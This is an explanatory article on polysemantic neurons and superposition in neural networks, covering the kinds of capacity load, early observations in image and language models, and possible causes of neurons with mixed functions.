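# Superposed computation in neural networks under high load, and the evidence from polysemantic neurons

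## Neurons, features and three kinds of load

An artificial neural network is a long arithmetic procedure that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. Its basic parts are neurons, named after the brain cells that inspired them. A network would be easiest to understand if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as the colour blue or French text. Researchers call such neurons monosemantic. Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection.

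A polysemantic neuron is hard to interpret because any of its functions could have produced a high value. Much of the research on such neurons concerns three questions: what kind of mixing is present, whether a shortage of capacity or a change in the data causes it, and how researchers can tell.

### From neurons to features

A neuron receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. For a neuron with two inputs,

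a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 1, and the neuron outputs 1. The inputs 0 and 1 give −1.5, and it outputs 0. Training sets the weights and the bias. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum.

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel on the same input, and its activation is the list of their activations. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also keep a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates by adding its output. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, this list holds 2,304 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

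A list of two numbers marks a point on graph paper, and a list of 2,304 numbers marks a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls this space activation space. A direction in it is a fixed pattern of values across the layer. For example, along the direction (1, 1), the values of two neurons increase by the same amount.

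A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Often the network represents it by how far the activation extends along one direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the whole activation h as a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each w is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's value on the present input, and d is the number of features. A feature with value zero adds nothing. The formula is an idealisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider it a useful approximation in some settings and list representations that do not fit it, among them features spread over several interacting subspaces.

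Single neurons are worth studying even if features are directions, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Inside a layer of such neurons, the individual axes therefore have a computational role that other directions lack. In the residual stream, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation singles out any axis, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful by itself.

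### A layer of two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and receives two signals, f and c, from earlier in the network. f is 1 when the text contains French, c is 1 when it contains computer code, and each is 0 otherwise. After training, A computes ReLU(f + c) and B computes ReLU(c).

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| An English letter | 0 | 0 |
| A French letter | 1 | 0 |
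| A program with English comments | 1 | 1 |
| A program with French comments | 2 | 1 |

Neuron A responds to both French and code, while neuron B responds only to code. A value of 1 from A alone could therefore mean either. The layer as a whole still loses no information, because B gives the code signal and A minus B gives the French signal. That subtraction is a reading along the direction (1, −1), which responds only to French even though A is mixed. "Mixed" therefore describes the particular neuron or direction that a researcher has chosen to study.

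This layer has two neurons for two features, so it is not crowded, but A is still polysemantic. Shi and colleagues give a more symmetrical case in which each of two features starts along its own neuron's axis. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features without losing any information. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not, by itself, a sign that a network has run out of room.

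A neuron can also respond to a concept without that response having a function in the network. For example, A would still respond to code even if no later part of the network used its value on programs. The definition that Barez and colleagues adopt accounts for this by calling a neuron polysemantic only if it takes large values for two distinct concepts and interventions on those values change the network's behaviour for both. The table above would not be enough to show that A meets this definition.

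"Mixed-mode computation" is not an established term in this area. The nearest use is in *NeuronScope* (2026), a method that gathers the texts on which a neuron is most active and sorts them into "semantic modes", one for each distinct concept. "Mixed-mode" has unrelated meanings in other fields. In *A novel canard-based mechanism for mixed-mode oscillations in a neuronal model* (2008), it describes rhythms in which large swings alternate with small ones. In works listed in *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (2017), a "mixed-mode" design is an analogue circuit with digital programming. Neuroscientists have an established term, "mixed selectivity", for brain cells that respond to combinations of the variables in a task. "Unit with mixed functions" is a plainer description that doesn't assume why the functions are mixed.

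Researchers look for such mixing with several tools. A sparse probe is a classifier trained to detect a named feature from only a few neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. A transcoder (Dunefsky, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*) is a wider replacement for a layer, and it approximates that layer's input-output behaviour with only a few of its own units active at once.

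### Storage, concurrent and computational load

When people say that a network is short of capacity, they may mean any of three kinds of load. *Storage load* is the number of features a layer represents per dimension. *Concurrent load* is the number of features active (nonzero) on the same input. *Computational load* is the number of functions a layer must compute per neuron. A function here is a new result computed from the incoming features, such as "French and code are both present".

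A layer that represents 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, has a storage load of 10, which is high, and a concurrent load of 3, which is low for a layer of that size. If the same layer receives inputs with 60 active features, the storage load stays at 10 but the concurrent load rises to 60. If the layer has only 100 features to represent, each can have its own dimension, and even 60 active at once need not interfere with one another. The computational load depends on what the network has to work out from the features, so none of these figures determines it. In the table below, the first three rows are invented examples and the last describes a network that researchers trained.

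| Features and dimensions | Functions and neurons | Storage load | Concurrent load | Computational load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features, 100 dimensions | 50 functions, 100 neurons | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 features, 100 dimensions | 50 functions, 100 neurons | 10 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 100 features, 100 dimensions | 50 functions, 100 neurons | 1 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 100 features, 1,000 dimensions | 100 functions, 50 neurons | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

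The network in the last row is a variant of the one in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026). Its task is to compute the ReLU of each of 100 input features with a single layer of 50 neurons. In this variant, the input features lie along nearly perpendicular directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, which has ample room to store them. Only the computing layer is short of space, with one neuron for every two functions.

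Storage load and concurrent load cause errors in combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, in which values may be negative, and must represent amounts of red, green and blue. It can assign them directions 120 degrees apart, with red along (1, 0), green along (−½, √3/2) and blue along (−½, −√3/2). The storage load is 3/2. Because the directions overlap, reading along the red direction gives the amount of red minus half the combined amount of green and blue. The unwanted part is *interference*, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions.

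A colour's point in the plane determines it uniquely as long as the colour contains at most two of the three ingredients. With all three present, different colours can share a point. A pale salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue lands on (1/3, 0), as does a dark red with only one third red. White, with all three at full strength, lands on (0, 0), the point for black. These collisions arise because the concurrent load rises from two to three, while the layer and its directions stay the same. They could not happen at a storage load of 1, with the three colours on three perpendicular axes.

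Computational load needs its own name because a layer wide enough to store results may not be wide enough to compute them. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Experimenters do not always distinguish storage from computation. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses "polysemantic load" for the general pressure on neurons to share features. Its test network must decide whether at least one of several clauses is true, and each clause is true only when all four of its inputs are. Adding clauses, which are the features here, or removing neurons increases the load. Sixteen clauses on eight neurons and eight clauses on four neurons both give a load of two clauses per neuron. This is mostly computational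 load as defined here, because the network has to detect each clause and not just store it.

The loads are much harder to estimate for large language models, but published dictionaries give a rough idea. *HalluSAE* (2026), a study of detecting false statements by language models, uses dictionaries of 131,072 directions for layers of Gemma-2-9B, or 36.6 directions per dimension. On average, about 31 of the 131,072 are active, or roughly one in 4,200. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. Both cases look like high storage load with low concurrent load.

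These figures need some caution because they count directions in a dictionary whose size researchers choose. About 65 per cent of the directions in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and about a million directions on the same layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, with targets of 10, 50 or 150 active directions at a time. The true number of features in such a layer is unknown, and using dictionary size in its place would give storage loads about sixty times apart for the same layer.

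### Sparsity and distribution shift

*Sparsity* means that only a few features are active on any one input. Most text is not in French, and most French text is not about bridges, so a network that represents both properties will seldom need both at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the typical situation as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. With 1,000 features, for example, there are about 166 million ways to choose which 3 are active.

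A simple model of sparsity gives every feature the same small probability p of being active, independently of the rest. The average concurrent load is then p times the number of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set p to 0.02 for their 100 features, so two are active on average, though about one input in twenty has five or more. If a network represents ten times as many features and p stays the same, the storage load and the average concurrent load both rise tenfold. To vary one load without the other, an experimenter has to change p.

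In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested whether real activations are sparse in this sense. They built measures that could recover the degree of sparsity in artificial data, then applied them to several language models. Sparse sums of directions described the models' activations accurately, and much better than they described control data. Activations were sparsest in the first and final layers. These results support sparsity as a working assumption, but they do not show that the directions found are the ones the network uses.

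*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which a network was trained or studied and the inputs it now receives. It can change what a unit appears to do without changing the unit. Suppose a researcher examines neuron A from the two-neuron layer on a collection of novels and newspapers that contains no code. A is active only on French, so the researcher reasonably labels it a French detector. Programmers then start to use the network, and A becomes active on programs with English comments. Its weights have not changed. A already had this second function, but nothing in the first collection activated it. If the network continues training on the new data, however, the weights may change and A may acquire a new function.

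A shift in the data can also change the load. If the new inputs are mostly programs with French comments, f and c are active together and the concurrent load rises from one to two. If A then behaves differently, the cause could be the shift or the higher load, and the only way to tell them apart is to compare inputs that differ in one and match in the other.

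## First observations of neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers described units with mixed functions well before they could look for them in large networks. In 1981 Geoffrey Hinton considered networks with distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. A single unit in such a network means little by itself. This was a way to design a network, and whether training would produce anything similar remained an open question.

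Arora and colleagues found a related kind of mixing in trained word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for each word in a body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The word "tie" has only one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), Arora and colleagues showed that such a vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have:

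v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing sense) + α₂ v(match sense) + …

They then recovered many of the senses with sparse coding, a forerunner of the sparse autoencoder. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) credit this work with the first observation of several features compressed into fewer dimensions. The senses mix because the method gives each spelling only one vector, but nothing comparable forces a neuron in an image model to respond to two unrelated objects.

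### Mixed neurons in image models

The simplest way to study such a neuron is to find the images that activate it most strongly. A researcher runs the network on a large set of images, records the neuron's activation on each one, and looks for something that the top twenty or so have in common. The answer depends on the image set, and it can be unclear which part of an image the neuron responded to. If every top image shows a dog on grass, the neuron may be responding to the grass rather than the dog.

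Feature visualisation builds an image instead of searching for one. The procedure starts from random noise and calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the step many times, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron more active, so the method gives causal evidence. Real photographs then show what activates the neuron in practice, and whether a second kind of image does so too. A single visualisation can miss one of the neuron's functions, because the procedure may settle on the first pattern it reaches. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* therefore also generated several images together and rewarded differences among them.

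That article and a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues were perhaps the first to identify neurons in image classifiers that respond to several unrelated features, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022). The best-known example, neuron 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Black and colleagues show another neuron in the same network that responds to dog noses and metal poles, "and maybe boats".

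Olah and colleagues regarded such neurons as a major obstacle to their goal of reading a network's algorithms from the weights between its neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features, which a researcher can't consider separately.

### Two functions, or one without a name?

A neuron may have a single function even if its top examples seem unrelated. Someone who had never learned what a mammal is might think a neuron that responds to whales, bats and cows is responding to three unrelated things. Cat faces and car fronts might also be related, since both have two bright round shapes side by side.

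If a neuron detects a property shared by the things known to activate it, it should also respond to other things with that property. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, gives the example that a neuron that supposedly detects "sleekness" should also respond to snakes and ferrets. According to the site, researchers have run such experiments on neurons like the cat-and-car one and found responses only to cats and cars. Similarly, a detector of paired bright shapes should respond to owls and binoculars but not to cat legs.

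Each such test rules out only a property that somebody has thought of. Feature visualisation is more convincing because it needs no list of candidate properties. Olah and colleagues report that visualising the cat-and-car neuron produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtler feature common to all of them. This makes a single hidden concept unlikely, though it can't exclude one that people would not recognise in a picture.

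The opposite mistake is also possible, because a neuron with one function can respond to very different images. InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for each direction, which inhibit each other and then feed into these neurons. They call a neuron that combines two cases of one thing in this way "multifaceted", and treat polysemantic neurons as the special case in which the facets are unrelated. Whether two facets are related is a judgement about the world, and there is no agreed rule for borderline cases.

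Showing that a neuron has only one function takes even more work. For neurons that detect curves, Olah and colleagues gathered seven kinds of evidence, including artificial images of curves at many angles and a replacement circuit with weights they set by hand. They still acknowledged that some rare second stimulus might activate these neurons.

### A car detector that feeds dog neurons

The most informative case in *Zoom In* shows how neurons come to mix unrelated features from one layer to the next. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and it appears to respond to nothing else. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car detector instead feeds several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs.

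The network had already separated cars from everything else before it combined them with dogs, so the mixing can't be explained by a need for shared neurons to tell the two apart. Olah and colleagues named this spreading of a feature over shared neurons "superposition" and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons. They expected it to work as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

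An example from Black and colleagues shows how a later layer could still read the car signal. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later car neuron could add the two and subtract a threshold, which one might set at 1:

car = ReLU(A + B − 1).

A wheel activates both neurons and gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A cat's ear or a dog's nose alone activates only one neuron and gives 1 − 1 = 0. But a picture of a cat beside a dog also activates both neurons and gives 1, which falsely indicates a car.

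The circuit is good evidence that a function can move from one dedicated neuron to several shared ones, but weaker evidence about why. Olah and colleagues examined the connections of a trained network and did not test whether the spreading changed with the number of neurons or features. A rotation of the features is also enough to cause such spreading. In 2026, Shi and colleagues revised the early picture by defining superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and whether their values can still be read back, rather than by how mixed the neurons look.

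### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

Language models posed the same problem on a larger scale. Black and colleagues found that one neuron in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, responds strongly to commas in lists, but also to adjectives such as "small" and "tired" and to some prepositions. Researchers could not tell how common such neurons were by inspecting them one at a time.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the inspection of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-2 first processed 50,000 texts, and for each neuron the researchers kept the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4, a much larger model, read such texts with the activations marked and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week".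 A second copy of GPT-4, given only the explanation, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless explanation.

Most scores were low, and they fell further in later layers. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. According to OpenAI's own post on the work, over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Other writers often quote the finding that short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Half of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, so this count is consistent with Atkinson and Feucht's note that a score of 0.718 is better than those of roughly 98.5 per cent of the neurons.

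The other 98 per cent of neurons may have scored low for reasons other than being polysemantic. OpenAI's post suggests that a neuron may be hard to describe briefly because it represents many concepts, or because it represents a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. GPT-4 may also have missed a simple explanation, since its explanations were worse than those that people wrote. The low scores therefore measure how often one method failed to find a short description, and they do not set an upper limit on the number of polysemantic neurons.

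Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched those predicted from the explanation, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, nearly five times the average for neurons. This result fits the idea that describable features often lie along directions that combine several neurons. But the comparison favours the directions, because the search selected them for high scores and the neurons were not selected that way.

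High scores need as much caution as low ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and separately collected text that activated the neuron. Only 64 per cent of the fitting words activated the neuron, and only 50 per cent of the text that activated it fitted the explanation. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one with "Thursday". Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some unexplained responses may have been weak. Even so, a neuron with a high-scoring explanation may well have other functions.

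The way Bills and colleagues scored explanations helps to account for the gap. Each score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if a text with "2001" is among the random five. If a fraction q of all texts contain "2001", the probability of that is

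1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

When q is 0.001, the probability is about 0.5%, and the faulty explanation nearly always gets a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons as their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. If one neuron carried the year, replacing its value with the one it has when the prompt is about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. Such tests showed little or no effect. A single neuron might fail the test because many others carry the same information, so the result doesn't show that the neurons are unused. Still, even the best-explained neurons in GPT-2 gave little evidence that one neuron performs one function.

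A single short phrase also describes a neuron with several functions poorly. *NeuronScope* later allowed explanations with several parts and revised them using the neuron's activations. These explanations scored higher on correlation than single-pass ones in three open language models. The higher scores are consistent with neurons having mixed functions, although a longer explanation can also fit the data more easily.

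### Early and middle layers of the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues started from features instead of neurons. They chose more than 100 features, such as "this text is French", and used sparse probes to find the few neurons that best predicted each one. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Many neurons in early layers seemed to be almost perfect detectors of two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Each of the 21 phrases tested had many such neurons, which were active on the phrase and inactive when either word appeared with a different partner. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

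That neuron also shows how much a list of top examples can depend on the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues first studied it on 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher with only that list would probably have called it a detector of German words about beauty. Other researchers had already found a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset.

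The phrases remain readable despite this sharing. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to many other things, some more strongly, but these differed from neuron to neuron. When the researchers added the three activations, the sum was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens they observed. Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at any token. A layer can therefore have a very high storage load of phrases with a concurrent load of at most one.

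This is stronger evidence of shared storage than a list of odd top-activating examples, since it shows how several mixed neurons jointly identify one feature. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to estimate how widespread the pattern is. In an idealised model of phrase detection, neurons need large incoming weights and strongly negative biases, so that weak, accidental matches stay below zero. This combination appeared mostly in the first quarter of the layers in every model they studied. The measurement is indirect because it counts neurons that look suited to sharing, not the features they share.

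In middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to have only one function. These respond to the general context of a passage, such as French, patent documents or the programming language Go. One neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although the word occurs in many programming languages. The researchers also set such neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron increased the error on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely affected other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. The models therefore used these neurons, but the largest model, which had over forty times as many neurons as the smallest, depended far less on any one of them.

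Gurnee and colleagues considered these neurons monosemantic but did not think they could prove it, because any ordinary sample would miss a function that appears once in a billion tokens. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, which could count as a second function or as part of the first. Several neurons that seemed to have mixed responses turned out to have a simpler description than the one the researchers had started with. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the test data, but in ordinary text it was active more often on section headings. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports responded to those sports in general, except for the "hockey" neuron, which apparently detected Canadian things.

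On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent each feature, as one would expect if features share neurons less when a model has more capacity. But parts of speech and two-word phrases took about as many neurons in large models as in small ones, and some very simple features, such as capital letters, took more in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one detector of capitals with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Larger models probably also learn more rare features, so the number of features may grow with the number of neurons. Comparing trained models of different sizes can't separate these effects.

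## Four reasons why a neuron can have mixed responses

A neuron may respond to both cats and cars for any of four reasons. The layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, so some must share neurons. It may have room for every feature but store them along directions that do not line up with the neurons. Chance at the start of training may have put both features on one neuron. Or a combination of the two may be useful to later layers. Only the first reason involves a shortage of capacity, and the examples that activate the neuron most strongly could look the same in all four cases.

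### Superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition with two parts. A set of features is in superposition if

1. the direction of every feature overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single decoder can read back every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

Two directions overlap when their inner product is not zero. To find it, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. A decoder is any procedure that estimates the features from the layer's activation. Its score for one feature is

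R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature).

A decoder scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it always outputs the feature's average. With a tolerance of 0.05, every feature must score at least 0.95.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a layer stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, as they should be. If both are active, h is 0 and the decoder wrongly reports that both are absent. This happens with probability p², so the score for each feature is

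R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

The score is 0.98 when p is 0.02 but only 0.57 when p is 0.3, so the same two directions count as superposition only if the features are rare. Without the ReLU in the decoder, the best possible estimate scores exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. Prieto and colleagues call this non-linear superposition, because no weighted sum of the activations can recover the features well enough. A linear probe could therefore fail on such a feature even though the layer represents it.

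In linear superposition, a weighted sum is enough to read out each feature, which is possible when features are correlated. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear in the same texts, and a layer stores both in one number with a weight of 1/√2 each. When both are present, the activation is √2, and multiplying it by 1/√2 gives the correct reading of 1 for each word. Half of each reading comes from the other word, so the interference helps. On an unusual text with "December" alone, both readings would be ½. Prieto and colleagues found a looser version of this in a network that compressed Wikipedia passages, each represented by which of 10,000 words it contained, into 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the months formed a circle, and "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas".

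Features can overlap and be recoverable even when a layer has enough neurons for all of them. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the direction for French is (1, 0) and the direction for code is (1, 1). Their inner product is 1, and A − B and B recover the two features exactly, so both parts of the definition hold even though the layer has as many neurons as features. Prieto and colleagues avoid this case by considering only layers with fewer dimensions than features. Shi and colleagues instead add a measure called the packing degree. This is the largest number of features that satisfy both parts of the definition, divided by the number of dimensions. It is 2 for the example with a single number (if p is small) and 1 for the French-and-code layer.

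Checking for a packing degree above 1 is the best test of whether a layer holds more features than dimensions. If it does, no change of coordinates could give each feature its own axis. However, the test requires the features' directions, which researchers know in a toy model but have to estimate in a trained network.

### Rotation

Suppose a layer stores f₁ along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and f₂ along (−1, 1)/√2. These are the two neuron axes turned by 45 degrees. The neurons' activations are

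n₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and n₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons respond to both features, but the inner product of the two feature directions is −½ + ½ = 0. Adding the activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly f₁, and subtracting n₁ from n₂ and dividing by √2 gives exactly f₂, even when both features are active. The features do not interfere with each other, so they are not in superposition.

A researcher can test for rotation by looking for a way to rotate the coordinates that gives every feature its own axis. Another sign of rotation is that features can be read accurately however many are active at once, whereas features in superposition begin to interfere when many are active.

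*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons in general to the free choice of coordinates. In its example, a system represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" along three separate axes. An equivalent system could represent them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and produce the same outputs, as long as the later weights changed to match. Every neuron would then respond to all three concepts. The new directions are not perpendicular, so the change is more than a rotation, but the three features still fit into three dimensions.

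Such a rotation is harmless only where no nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If the two neurons in the 45-degree example pass through a ReLU and f₂ alone is active, n₁ changes from −0.71 to 0. The reading of f₁ is then 0.5 when it should be 0. A large enough bias could prevent this by keeping both sums positive. Rotation is therefore a natural explanation for a mixed coordinate in the residual stream, where no operation singles out any axis. It is less convincing for neurons that follow a ReLU, such as the cat-and-car neuron. Even there, a network could represent its features as combinations of neurons, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field.

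Training might favour a rotated arrangement because it can make signals stronger, according to an informal proposal called "symmetric mixtures". Language models and classifiers usually train on a loss that keeps falling as the score of the correct answer rises further above the others, so stronger signals are an advantage. Suppose no weight can be larger than 1. If two features, f₁ and f₂, stay on separate neurons, two layers of weights can multiply each by at most 1 × 1 = 1. If the first layer instead computes f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, the second can add these to get 2f₁ and subtract them to get 2f₂. Both signals are then twice as strong and still do not interfere.

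The proposal came from studying a small network trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network mixed two signals throughout its first weights although it had room to keep them apart. Undoing the mixture made the later weights sparse and much easier to read. It is unclear how far this extends to larger networks. The argument depends on a limit on each individual weight, and the proposal includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, as such a limit. But weight decay usually applies to the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation does not change, so by itself it would not favor mixing the features.

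### Accidents of training

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can end up sharing a neuron even when each could have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report of the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this happens in a small network. The network receives one feature at a time, passes it through a layer with at least as many neurons as features, and has to reproduce it. All the weights start at random values.

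During training, the need to reproduce a feature makes each of its weights grow in proportion to its current size, while a penalty called L1 regularisation shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones fall to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight for it.

With m neurons, two given features start out with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs match, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs differ, the neuron becomes positive for one feature and negative for the other. A ReLU at the output tells the two apart, so nothing in training separates them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, and about half of the pairs that meet have opposite signs.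 The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m).

For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives an expected 64 shared neurons. For 4,096 neurons it still gives 4, although there are sixteen neurons for every feature. The formula fitted experiments across this range fairly well. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons.

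Adding neurons therefore tests whether sharing is necessary or accidental. Sharing is no longer necessary once there is a neuron for every feature, but accidental sharing continues well past that point and declines only gradually.

A second test keeps the network's size fixed and changes how training starts. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes networks that began training with a negative average bias. Their neurons became about as monosemantic as those in the best network trained with an L1 penalty on activations, and their loss was at least as low. If a network of the same size can do a task equally well with less mixing, the extra mixing was not necessary.

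*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests repairing a shared neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. Ideally, each copy would then specialise in one feature. But this would be a poor test of what caused the mixed responses, because the extra neuron would also relieve a real shortage of neurons.

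The result may depend on no two features ever being active together in this network. In a comment on *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that the sharing would mostly disappear if features were often active together, because their positive and negative contributions would cancel and training would favor separating them. The reply was that unrelated features seldom appear together in practice. Neither side had tested how much sharing remains as features become active together more often.

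L1 regularisation also matters, because without it nothing ties the features to individual neurons, and every neuron would respond to every feature, as in a rotated layer. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions dropout, a training method that sets random neurons to zero. A feature spread over several neurons can survive the loss of one, so this kind of mixing is more useful than accidental.

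Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs have the same arrangement, h = f₁ − f₂, as the superposition example. Features can therefore meet both parts of the definition of superposition by accident. The definition describes how a network stores its features, regardless of whether it had to store them that way.

### Useful combinations

Neuroscientists have long studied neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of the variables in a task. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for flexible behaviour. Many of the neurons responded to confusing mixtures of the task's variables. The researchers could still read each variable from the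 whole group of neurons, even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. They argued that nonlinear mixtures allow a simple readout to compute many more functions.

For example, suppose a readout must be active when exactly one of two conditions, a and b, holds. It can only compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. It must be inactive when neither condition holds, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because each condition alone has to activate the readout. But then the two weights together exceed it too, and the readout is wrongly active when both conditions hold. A neuron that computes M = ReLU(a + b − 1) solves the problem:

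| a | b | M | a + b − 2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

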